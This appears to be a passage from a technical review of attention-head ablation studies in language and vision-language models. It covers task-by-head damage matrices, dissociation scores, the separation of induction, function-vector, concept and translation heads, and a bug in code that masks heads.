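Li and colleagues built an early matrix of this kind with BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once and is mostly useful for classifying it. The base version has 144 heads. They trained it on five tasks together. Two of them, QNLI and AG's News, also formed the pair discussed earlier. The others were MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and SST-2 (whether a sentence is positive or negative). For each task they masked the 30% of heads with the highest gradient scores, which is 43 heads. Their accuracies, averaged over three training runs, give these drops in percentage points:

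| Heads masked | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG's News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | **25.7** | 16.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| QQP | 21.4 | **18.2** | 29.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| QNLI | 24.6 | 16.7 | **32.8** | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| AG's News | 18.0 | 11.4 | 20.9 | **14.5** | 7.0 |
| SST-2 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 8.0 | **9.6** |
| Random | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In every column, masking the task's own heads did the most damage, so all 20 head-set contrasts are positive. Some margins are small. Masking the MNLI heads hurt MNLI only one point more than masking the QNLI heads did, and Li and colleagues do not report how much these figures varied between runs. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. If the five head sets were interchangeable, all 120 ways of assigning them to the five tasks would be equally likely, and only one matches every task with the set that damages it most. For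 a two-by-two table, the same reasoning gives a probability of one half.

Masking the QNLI heads lowered accuracy most on QNLI, but masking any of the other four sets also lowered accuracy more on QNLI than on the task the set came from. For example, masking the SST-2 heads lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on SST-2 and 16.3 points on QNLI.

The matrix also has large drops off the diagonal, where the masked heads were chosen for a different task. Masking random heads lowered QNLI accuracy from 90.26% to 85.05%, but masking the heads chosen for sorting news lowered it to 69.35%. Averaged over the five tasks, masking a task's own heads lowered scores by 20.1 points, masking another task's heads by 13.5, and masking random heads by 2.5. A study with only a random-head control would have found that the chosen heads did 17.7 points more damage than random ones, but 11.1 of those points, or almost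 two-thirds, also appear when the heads come from a different task. One reason is that any two of the chosen sets shared between 58% and 84% of their heads, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

It is possible to separate these influences more formally. Write the drop on task $j$ after masking set $i$ as

$$D_{ij}=\mu+h_i+t_j+s_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all 25 drops (14.9 points), $h_i$ is how much more damage set $i$ does than the average set, $t_j$ is how much more fragile task $j$ is than the average task, and $s_{ij}$ is whatever remains for that particular pairing. Specialisation should appear in $s_{ij}$. For AG's News and its own heads, the first three terms predict a drop of 5.6 points, and the actual drop was 14.5. For QQP and its own heads, they predict 15.4 and the actual drop was 18.2.

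Differences between tasks account for about 77% of the variation in the table, differences between sets for 4%, and particular pairings of set and task for 19%. The figure for sets is low because all five did similar amounts of damage, not because the damage was small. These shares, like task contrasts, depend on measuring damage in percentage points.

### Below the threshold

Li and colleagues condense each column into a dissociation score, which compares a task's own heads with the average of the other four sets. The scores are 7.3% for MNLI, 5.3% for QQP, 9.8% for QNLI, 11.1% for AG's News and 3.3% for SST-2. (Their table swaps the QNLI and AG's News scores, but the accuracies give these values.) The average is about 7.3%, below the 10% that Li and colleagues require for "distinct" specialisation between two tasks. They still conclude that specialisation evolved during training, and the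 positive scores support this, but the effect is modest by their own standard.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, subtracts the largest damage that masking a set of heads does to any other task from the damage it does to the target task. This is stricter than subtracting the average damage across the other tasks. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke looked for heads that served arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times or factual recall, and found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Two more sets damaged their target but also did broader harm, and three failed the test.

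If we applied the same rule to the rows of the BERT matrix, only the QNLI heads would pass. Part of the reason is that Quirke measures damage by the log-probability of the right answer for every task, which is easier to compare across tasks than accuracies on different benchmarks. The other reason is that Li and colleagues chose heads by ranking their importance to a task, while Quirke ranked them by selectivity. Quirke's result, like the filtered heads of Bair and colleagues, therefore shows only that selective sets exist.

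### What training and similar tasks do to the score

Li and colleagues also trained seven models on each of the ten possible pairs of tasks. Every score was positive, so by their definition every pair showed a double dissociation. Some of these dissociations were very weak. For BERT trained on MNLI and SST-2, the score was 13.8% for MNLI and 0.2% for SST-2. BERT's average score was at least 10% in four of the ten pairs.

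As a control, they froze BERT's internal weights and trained only the output layers. The average score across the ten pairs fell by 6.3 points, to about 2.5%, and no pair reached 10%. So the method does not automatically produce high scores, and most of the selectivity seems to have developed while the model was learning the tasks. But a frozen model usually performs worse on such tasks, so a floor effect could explain part of the fall.

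Li and colleagues also found that the more alike two tasks were, the lower their dissociation score. This held for all four of their measures of similarity, one of which used models' representations of sentences to predict brain scans of people reading. The evidence comes from only ten pairs of tasks, and each task appears in four of them, so the data points are not independent.

An obvious alternative is the format of the input. MNLI, QQP and QNLI present two sentences, and AG's News and SST-2 present one text. BERT's scores averaged 12.7% for pairs of tasks with different formats and 3.0% for pairs with the same format. To separate format from content, Li and colleagues made a two-text version of AG's News, called AG-Pair, in which the model decides whether two news items are on the same topic. If format were responsible, AG-Pair should dissociate less from QNLI and more from SST-2 than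 the original did. The scores hardly moved:

| Pair of tasks | Average dissociation score |
|---|---|
| AG's News and QNLI | 10.1% |
| AG-Pair and QNLI | 10.6% |
| AG's News and SST-2 | 3.5% |
| AG-Pair and SST-2 | 4.1% |

In the experiments with QNLI, masking each task's own heads lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 85.9% on AG's News and from 94.5% to 56.2% on AG-Pair. The evidence suggests that having two texts makes a task more fragile without changing how selective its heads are.

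*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) also found that heads chosen for one task can matter for similar tasks, in this case in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers chose 16 heads for each of six image-classification datasets and tested each group of heads on all six. They reversed the sign of the heads' outputs, which changes the residual stream twice as much as setting them to zero. Reversing the heads chosen for handwritten digits also considerably impaired the recognition of photographed digits, and vice versa. The same was true of two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Reversing the heads chosen for digits also impaired the recognition of traffic signs, perhaps because many signs contain numbers.

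Some of this overlap may come from the selection method. Basile and colleagues ranked heads by how well a dataset's class names could account for the heads' output, and the two digit datasets have the same ten classes. But the drop in performance on traffic signs is harder to explain this way. Masking random heads from the same layers reduced performance much less or not at all.

A dissociation score therefore depends on which other tasks are in the matrix. In BERT, the score for QNLI is 3.7% when the comparison heads come from QQP, which also uses sentence pairs, and 18.2% when they come from SST-2. A researcher could raise QNLI's average by adding tasks unlike it, or lower it by adding more sentence-pair tasks, without changing the model.

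### Eight functions in vision-language models

Vision-language models allow larger matrices because looking at a picture and reasoning about it involve many abilities. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach Ma and colleagues used for text. Its dataset, CogVision, breaks 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 steps and gives each step one of eight labels. Three are mainly visual: recognising basic features such as colour, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five are extracting information from text, recalling knowledge from text, mathematics, inference and decision-making.

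Jiang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each head and function, and ranked the heads by how accurately their outputs identified the function. They masked the top 10% of heads in six models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. They used another language model to judge whether the answers were correct, and a second score, with the same thresholds as *Cognitive Mirrors*, to measure how closely the answers resembled a reference.

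Eight functions allow 56 comparisons between a function's own heads and another function's heads in each model. Jiang and colleagues masked heads for one function and tested another, such as masking heads for textual knowledge and testing visual knowledge. They report that masking the tested function's own heads caused a significantly larger drop. However, they present these scores in a graph rather than a table, and the significance tests they list compare functional heads with random heads, which tests only whether the functional heads are important. Of these 48 comparisons, 11 have a p-value above 0.05, and another rounds to exactly 0.05. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, masking the heads for visual knowledge (p = 0.43) or for extracting information (p = 0.66) had no detectably different effect from masking random heads.

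Jiang and colleagues also found that 18% of the functional heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function. Whether that is a lot depends on how they drew the line. If a functional head is any head in the top 10% for at least one function, eight random sets of that size would overlap more:

$$\frac{1-0.9^8-8(0.1)(0.9^7)}{1-0.9^8}\approx 0.33$$

By chance, then, about a third of the heads would belong to two or more sets, so an overlap of 18% would mean that the functions are unusually separate. Jiang and colleagues also describe a smaller group of heads whose probes were over 90% accurate. In sets that small, chance would produce an overlap of less than 5%, so 18% would be high.

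The way they masked heads changed the picture too. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B they compared three methods: scaling the heads' values down to a thousandth, patching in the heads' activity from a random question about another function, and patching in the average activity for that other function. The table gives the resemblance score after masking each function's own heads:

| Function | Scaling | Random patch | Average patch |
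|---|---|---|---|
| Textual knowledge recall | 62.86 | 24.29 | 21.43 |
| Extracting information | 81.48 | 57.41 | 55.56 |
| Mathematics | 2.43 | 17.07 | 34.15 |

Mathematics collapses under scaling while recall survives fairly well, but recall does worse than mathematics under average patching, so which task looks more affected depends on the method. The table has no results for random heads under the patching methods, so it is unclear how much of the damage to recall is specific to the recall heads and how much would follow from patching foreign activity into any heads.

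### Scores that fall too far

Jiang and colleagues checked whether their heads mattered outside CogVision. They masked the heads for recognising objects and scenes on OK-VQA, whose questions about pictures need outside knowledge, and the mathematics heads on Clevr-Math, which asks for sums about simple shapes. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | Clevr-Math before | Clevr-Math after |
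|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 55 | 70 | 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 | 44 | 20 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 | 53 | 93 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

The paper describes this as a significant drop across all models, but on OK-VQA only one model lost more than three points. On Clevr-Math, scores collapsed for two models, fell 11 points for a third, and rose nine points for a fourth. The two Gemma models' scores were already too low to fall much. The heads found on CogVision transferred well to other questions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but unevenly in the other models.

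A score of zero is not necessarily good evidence of specialisation either. In one example, Jiang and colleagues masked the heads for understanding text in a model that had correctly said where drivers should stop. It then answered "Your answer here", which looks like a placeholder. The model may have stopped following the instructions rather than lost one particular function. If so, it would probably fail at the other seven functions too, and a full matrix of scores would show this.

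Their results include a small block of such a matrix. They masked heads for five earlier functions in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one function at a time, and scored later steps in mathematics, inference and decision-making that the model had originally answered correctly. All 15 scores fell, by 27 to 83 points. As in the similar experiment on Llama, mistakes could spread from one step to the next. Without a random-head comparison, it is hard to conclude more than that none of these functions failed alone.

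*Attention in Space* has a similar gap. It covers eight functions related to spatial reasoning, in models of up to 90 billion parameters, and compares each function's heads with random heads but not with the heads for other functions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge's score for spatial perception was 80.04% with random heads masked and 57.69% with the spatial heads masked. However, another table in the paper gives the same 80.04% for the unmodified model. The random-head and unmodified scores also match for InternVL3-2B and both Llama models. Either masking random heads left these scores unchanged to two decimal places, or some of the scores are mislabelled. Until this is resolved, the study's random-head control provides little evidence.

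The researchers then masked the spatial-perception heads on four outside benchmarks and found large drops on all of them. On VSR, where the model says whether a description of a picture is true or false, accuracy fell from 62–66% to 18–24% in three models. A model that had lost only its spatial perception should do no worse than guessing, which would give about 50%, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of the questions. The experiment included no off-target task to measure how much masking damaged other abilities.

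### Reading the rest of the table

Video transformers, like BERT, have heads that are important across functions. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, ranked the 384 heads of four video transformers by their importance for recognising actions, then masked the top quarter. In one of the models, V-JEPA, this lowered accuracy by 34.3 points on actions, 30.6 on objects, 31.1 on the direction of movement and 19.3 on whether an action had succeeded. Masking the bottom quarter slightly raised all four scores. A separate ranking for objects shared 34 to 57 of its top 96 heads with the action ranking, depending on the model, compared with 24 expected by chance. Yang and colleagues tested only the action heads across tasks, so their results fill just one row of a matrix, but they show little sign of specialisation.

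Heads that matter to many tasks matter more to some than to others. Bair and colleagues count L0H31 among the universal heads of Llama 3.1 8B, yet masking it lowers the coding score by 47.0 points and the mathematics score by only 5.8. Masking L1H31, another universal head, lowers the coding score by 40.9 points and the mathematics score by 81.2. Masking two sets that contain different universal heads could therefore produce a contrast between coding and mathematics even if neither set contained a head devoted to either task.

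The damage off the diagonal can also be very small. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a matrix of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using neurons in the feed-forward layers instead of attention heads. The tasks covered four domains, which were language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Masking the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

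Several differences could explain the contrast with BERT. Han and colleagues masked 0.1% of the neurons rather than 30% of the heads, and their models had not been trained specifically on the 46 tasks. Their selection method also partly filters out general importance. It compares two versions of a problem with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and multiplies the change in each neuron's activity by that neuron's estimated effect on the answer. A neuron that is equally active in both versions scores zero, however important it is. The gradient score that Li and colleagues used doesn't filter out general importance, so a head that supports every task will rank highly for every task, and masking any of the five sets will remove it.

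The strong diagonal in BERT still rules out a single shared resource. If all the tasks relied on one resource, the five sets of heads would rank in the same order in every column, apart from ties, but the AG's News heads do the most damage to AG's News and only the fourth most to QNLI. However, the table contains no example of one ability failing by itself. Every set that impaired a task other than QNLI also lowered the QNLI score by at least 16 points.

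Two different arrangements would produce this matrix. The five sets may share a core of heads that every task needs, with a few specialised heads added to each. Or most of the heads may serve all five tasks to different degrees, with no clear line between shared and specialised heads. Masking a whole set cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it removes the shared heads together with the unshared ones.

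## Separating head sets that overlap or do similar work

In the BERT experiment, masking the heads for one task also removed most of the heads for another. The same problem can arise in larger models when two functions are similar. For example, a model must find a word earlier in the prompt both to copy it and to translate it, and a selection method may not separate the two kinds of head. Some researchers address this by predicting which tasks a model should still perform after each set is masked, and what kinds of mistakes it should make. Others leave the shared heads unmasked.

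### Copying tokens and copying words

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. Repeating this step copies a text token by token. Translation can't work this way, because a word and its translation rarely split into matching tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have heads that copy the meaning of a whole word at once. They call these concept induction heads, and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

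The idea comes from research on reading. Many psychologists think that people read by two routes, one that turns letters into sounds and one that goes straight from a written word to its meaning. People with deep dyslexia have lost the first route, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". If language models copy by two routes, masking the token heads should lead to similar mistakes.

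To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens appears twice. The first time, a word such as "waxwing" follows it, which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After the second string, the model should therefore produce "waxwing" again. A corrupted version replaces everything in the first half with other random tokens, leaving nothing to copy. The researchers took a head's output at the last token before the second "waxwing", patched it into the corrupted prompt, and measured how much more likely "ax" became one step later. A head that copies only the next token should help with "w" but not with "ax". For a word with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and a random sequence $r_1, r_2, \dots$ in its place, the two scores are

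$$\text{concept score}(h)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[P(c_2\mid \text{patch } h)-P(c_2)\big]$$

$$\text{token score}(h)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[P(r_1\mid \text{patch } h)-P(r_1)\big]$$

The heads that most raised the probability of the second of several random tokens had at most a third of the effect of the best concept heads, so concept heads do not simply copy lists of tokens. Scores for the two effects were uncorrelated in Llama 3 8B and negatively correlated in Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. But masking many heads together is the stronger test, because the effects of single heads were tiny. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head.

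### Tasks that should survive

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words, followed by a second list with the words' translations, synonyms, antonyms or copies, and scored the first token of the last answer. They applied mean masking to the top heads of each kind, with averages taken from ordinary documents. The two-route account makes a prediction for every task:

| Task | Token heads masked | Concept heads masked |
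|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Survives |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Survives | Fails |
| Copying English words or putting them in capitals | Survives | Survives |

Masking one set of heads should not stop a model from doing the tasks in the last row, because it can do them by either route. Llama 2 7B behaved as predicted on all of these tasks.

Comparing two averages would lose much of this information. If masking the token heads wiped out nonsense copying and left English copying intact, the average for the two copying tasks would fall by half, just as it would if each task lost half its accuracy. Only the first result fits the two-route account. A double dissociation between nonsense copying and translation would also fit other explanations, such as the token heads handling unfamiliar text and the concept heads handling foreign languages. If that were so, masking the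 concept heads should not have impaired English synonyms and antonyms, but it did.

English copying might also survive masking because it is easy, rather than because the model has two ways of doing it. Masking both sets of heads together would help to distinguish these explanations, since copying should then fail if each set had been compensating for the loss of the other. Feucht and colleagues report masking the sets only one at a time, but the models' mistakes provide some evidence.

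With the top 32 token heads masked, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was meant to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and dropped the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line instead of copying it. We would expect these mistakes from a model that copies by meaning. If the task were merely easy, the models should have copied the text correctly, and general damage would more likely have produced garbled or unrelated text.

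These are single examples, though, and a count of how often the models preserved the meaning would be better evidence. Feucht and colleagues also chose to mask 32 heads because this produced paraphrases without stopping copying altogether. Llama 3 was the only model whose rewritten code was still correct. When the models had to write out a whole list of English words, OLMo and Pythia copied none of them, although Pythia did fairly well when it only had to supply the last word.

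Word length could also explain some of the results, because the concept score needs words of at least two tokens and so might pick heads that process long words rather than meanings. To check, the researchers repeated the test in Llama 2 7B with words of one, two or three tokens. Masking concept heads and masking token heads had clearly different effects on longer words. With one-token words the difference remained but was smaller, and masking concept heads did less harm to translation. Token heads may therefore help to translate one-token words.

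The pattern was less clean in some other models. In OLMo, masking concept heads also impaired nonsense copying. In Pythia, masking token heads also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms, which Feucht and colleagues say they cannot explain well. They note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of head may be partly fused. Masking Pythia's concept heads still impaired meaning-based tasks much more than it impaired verbatim copying, so only the prediction for its token heads failed.

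### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads have been a leading explanation for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A rival explanation is function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Adding those outputs to another prompt can make the model perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

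Their induction score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice. It measures how much of a head's attention goes from each repeated token to the token that came next the first time. The FV score uses prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as words and their antonyms. Shuffling the answers produces a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ that no longer shows what the task is. The score measures how much a head's average output on intact prompts, $\bar a_h$, helps the model to find the right answer $y$ anyway:

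$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(h)=P(y\mid \tilde p,\; a_h:=\bar a_h)-P(y\mid \tilde p)$$

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the 12 models, and 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. They conclude that the two kinds are mostly distinct, but small sets often share no heads just by chance. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and two random sets of 20 would share none about two-thirds of the time. The same caution applies to *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which found no overlap between FV heads and the heads that let a model learn off-by-one addition (1 + 1 = 3) from examples.

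In most models, a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high FV scores. The way these heads develop during training may explain this. Yin and Steinhardt followed the Pythia models through 143,000 training steps and saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose, while no head changed from FV to induction.

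This relationship makes ordinary masking hard to interpret. An FV head at the 92nd percentile for induction is in the top 10% of induction heads, though not the top 2%. Masking the top 10% by induction score therefore removes it too, and any damage to few-shot learning could come from losing its FV role.

### Ablation with exclusion

To separate induction heads from FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion. They worked down the list of induction heads, skipping any in the top 2% by FV score, and did the reverse for FV heads. They mean-masked between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the FV scores.

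Without exclusion, masking FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads. As more heads were masked, the effect of masking induction heads approached that of masking FV heads. With exclusion, masking FV heads still reduced accuracy greatly, but in models above 1 billion parameters, masking induction heads reduced it only about as much as masking random heads. Most of the effect of induction heads without exclusion therefore seems to have come from heads that also scored highly as FV heads.

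Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a gap that earlier research had treated as a sign of in-context learning. On this measure, called the token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more:

| Measure | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, the two kinds had similar effects | Above 1 billion, FV heads mattered much more and induction heads about as much as random ones |
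| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million, neither kind mattered much more than random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads mattered more, though the gap shrank with size |

In the larger models, this is a double dissociation. But the token-loss difference can hide damage, because it subtracts one loss from another. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If masking FV heads raises both losses by 0.3, the difference is still 0.4. If masking induction heads raises the first loss by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, the difference falls to 0.2, although the loss at the 500th token is 2.9 in both cases.

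*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in three models, found the same double dissociation, and measured the damage at each position. After the first few tokens, masking FV heads hurt early predictions more than masking induction heads did. The damage from masking FV heads then stayed roughly level, while the damage from masking induction heads grew through the text. Both kinds of head therefore help to predict ordinary text, and the token-loss difference mainly reflects induction heads, whose contribution grows with position.

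The few-shot comparison is biased towards FV heads. The FV score measures how much a head contributes to right answers in few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing keeps the questions from overlapping, but FV heads are still selected for the ability being tested. Feucht and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing both of their head sets with the same kind of patching experiment. Choosing induction heads by their effect on copying, rather than by where they attend, would make the comparison fairer.

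### What exclusion costs

Exclusion leaves out heads that score highly for both functions. If a model uses the same heads for both, this removes the evidence of overlap and makes the functions look more separate than they are. Yin and Steinhardt's result supports the narrower conclusion that larger models can do few-shot learning without many of their induction heads as long as they keep their top FV heads. It does not show that copying contributes nothing, because a head that does both jobs may need its induction behaviour to supply information for the task.

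Yin and Steinhardt consider whether FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They argue against this, noting that masking FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly harms performance. However, their rule excludes only the top 2% of heads by induction score, and a typical FV head is around the 90th to 95th percentile, so most FV heads remain in the supposedly exclusive set and may still do some induction. A high percentile does not prove that they do, because most heads have very low scores, but a rule based on the size of the score would separate the two mechanisms better than one based on rank.

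Exclusion can also make the random control unfair. Yin and Steinhardt say only that their control heads were randomly sampled. If they drew them from the whole model, masking 20% of heads at random in a model with 1,024 heads would remove about four of the top 20 FV heads, while the induction set would contain none. Induction heads could then still matter even if masking them did no more damage than masking the random set, because the random set would include several of the most important FV heads. The control should follow the same exclusion rule as the sets it is compared with. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) partly does this by keeping the top 300 induction heads out of its random sets.

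Researchers could also test the heads that exclusion leaves out by masking three groups of equal size: heads that score highly only for the first function, only for the second, and for both. If masking the shared group caused most of the damage to both functions, the functions would depend on a common core of heads, even if the other two groups showed a clear contrast.

Researchers can separate the mechanisms by changing a model's training instead of choosing which heads to skip. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studied Hapax, a model whose training discouraged verbatim copying. Hapax still developed FV heads and concept heads, and its FV heads still mattered for few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. FV heads can evidently form without the usual pressure to copy, even if many begin as induction heads in ordinary training.

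### Language and meaning in translation

Masking two different sets of heads can lower accuracy equally even when the heads do different things. Feucht and colleagues found that masking FV heads lowered translation accuracy as much as masking concept heads did, and in both of their Llama models the top concept head was also the top FV head. To tell the two kinds apart, they patched head outputs from one translation prompt into another in Llama 2 7B. Patching the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one made the model translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Patching the FV heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made it translate the German word into English. The concept heads carried the word's meaning and the FV heads carried the output language, although the FV patch did not work for every combination of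 languages.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for a similar division in whole sentences. They gave models five example translations and corrupted them in two ways. The first replaced the translations with correct ones in a mix of other languages, which hid the language the model should write in. The second replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language, which hid that the task was translation. They called a head a "language head" if restoring its normal output counteracted the first corruption, and a "translation head" if it counteracted the second.

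The top 5% of heads of each kind in Gemma 3 12B had a Jaccard index of 0.13, meaning that each set shares about 23% of its heads with the other. Lasnier and colleagues correctly call the sets mostly disjoint, but the overlap is more than four times the 5% expected from two random sets of that size.

The researchers then gave Gemma an explicit instruction to translate and masked 1% of its heads. When it translated from English, masking language heads made it switch languages mid-sentence. One translation began in French, switched to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and finished in English. With translation heads masked, the model stayed in French but left things out. It reduced two sentences about the scientific method to the statement that science aims to understand the world around us. Masking random heads had much less effect on translation.

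The different mistakes are better evidence for separating the two sets of heads than the quality scores. Even a perfect translation gets a BLEU score near zero if it is in the wrong language. When the model translated from English, masking language heads lowered BLEU more than masking translation heads did, which could wrongly suggest that language heads matter more to meaning. The researchers also used a program to identify the language of each output, which showed that the model had largely lost the ability to stay in the right language when its language heads were masked.

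For translation into English, masking translation heads instead caused the sharper fall in quality, while the model kept writing in English whichever heads were masked. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to English because it was trained mostly on English text. The two halves of the dissociation therefore come from opposite directions of translation. Language heads clearly mattered more to the choice of language when the model translated from English, but the quality scores in that direction could not isolate meaning. The evidence that translation heads matter more to quality comes from translation into English, where the model never chose the wrong language and the effects of the two head sets on that choice could not be compared. A score for meaning that ignored the output language could test both halves on the same sentences.

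The example outputs also don't always match the heads' labels. When asked to translate the passage about the scientific method with its language heads masked, the model wrote a new English paragraph on the subject, so masking affected more than the output language. With translation heads masked, it translated the sentence about carbon dioxide perfectly. Steering had the opposite effects to masking, but less clearly. When the researchers gave the model no instructions and added only the translation heads' average outputs, it often expressed the right meaning in Chinese or Spanish instead of French. When they added only the language heads' outputs, it wrote French, but sometimes just the word "Vrai" ("true").

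### Content and abstract relations

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* separates two functions that operate on the same short problems. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model has to say where the painting is now. Replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes the content but not the answer, while replacing "North" with "South" changes both the abstract relation and the answer. The researchers patched in each head's activity from both kinds of altered problem and measured how this changed the model's preference for the right answer. They then subtracted one score from the other to rank heads as content-sensitive or abstraction-sensitive.

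People's answers to such problems depend heavily on content. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% correctly said that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. The study tested which heads make the same problems hard for models as for people. In Gemma 4 12B, masking content heads lowered the correlation with human accuracy by about 0.2 more than masking either abstraction heads or random heads. The differences averaged 0.12 to 0.14 across 15 models.

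Masking content heads has a less consistent effect on the model's own accuracy. Across the 15 models, it weakened the preference for the right answer more than masking random heads did, but in Gemma 4 12B it weakened that preference less than random masking did. In that model, the content heads affect which problems are hard but are not especially important for solving them.

Masking content heads did more harm than masking abstraction heads on both measures, possibly because content heads are more important in general. Content heads also tend to be in earlier layers, and the random control, unlike Huang's second control, does not match heads by layer.

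Ranking heads by the difference between their content and abstraction scores partly excludes heads that serve both functions. A head with a content score of 0.9 and an abstraction score of 0.8 has a difference of 0.1, so it ranks below a head with scores of 0.3 and 0, even though it responds three times as strongly to content. Heads that serve both functions therefore end up in the middle of the ranking. This affects the random control, which the researchers drew from heads outside both sets. The control contains none of the heads under test, but it draws on the middle of the ranking, where the shared heads are.

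It also limits how many heads they can mask. The two rankings are exact opposites, so choosing $k$ heads from each end of a model with $N$ heads leaves $N-2k$ for the control. A separate random set of $k$ heads exists only if

$$N-2k\ge k,\quad\text{or}\quad k\le \frac{N}{3}$$

The study describes masking up to half of all heads, which would leave no heads for such a control. Even with close to one-third of heads masked, the five random draws would be almost identical, so their average would give little information about chance.

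The design could still test both directions, because masking each set of heads should cause different mistakes on the altered problems. A model with its abstraction heads masked should tend to give the same answer whether the painting starts north or south of Ali, while one with its content heads masked should distinguish north from south but treat the painting and the mountain alike.

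## Checks on implementation, measurement and chance

All of these designs depend on the code masking the heads the researcher has chosen. Huang checked an existing program for masking heads in GPT-2 small and found that it masked something other than the chosen heads. This error is easy to make, and it is hard to notice because the model still runs and its scores still change.

### Masking in the wrong place

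The code has to apply a mask before it multiplies the joined outputs of a layer's heads by the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, the joined vector has 768 numbers, 64 from each of 12 heads, and the multiplication gives another 768 numbers to add to the residual stream.

Before the multiplication, each block of 64 numbers belongs to one head, but afterwards every number is a weighted sum over all 12 heads. The faulty program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication, which removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the chosen head's in place.

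Imagine a layer with two heads that produce one number each, $u=3$ and $v=1$, and an output matrix that turns them into the pair $(u+v,\ u-v)$:

| Intervention | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) |
| First head set to zero before the multiplication | (1, −1) |
| First number set to zero after the multiplication | (0, 2) |

The second row contains only what the second head writes. The third row still depends on both heads, since its second number is $u-v$.

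Huang masked each of the 144 heads in both ways on a word-copying task. The two sets of effects correlated at only 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under one method were all different from the top five under the other. Two random sets of five would also share no heads about 84% of the time, so the faulty program was no better than chance at finding the most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again shared no heads.

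In a cross-function experiment, this error could hide real specialisation. If the retrieval heads and the recall heads were in the same layers, masking either set would remove parts of both.

Huang's code includes tests that catch the problem before an experiment starts. They check that the mask changes only the chosen head's numbers before the multiplication, and that removing the mask restores the original output exactly. Models whose heads share keys and values need a further check. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, four heads share each value vector, so zeroing the vector before the model passes it to them would mask all four.

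### Scores that cannot move

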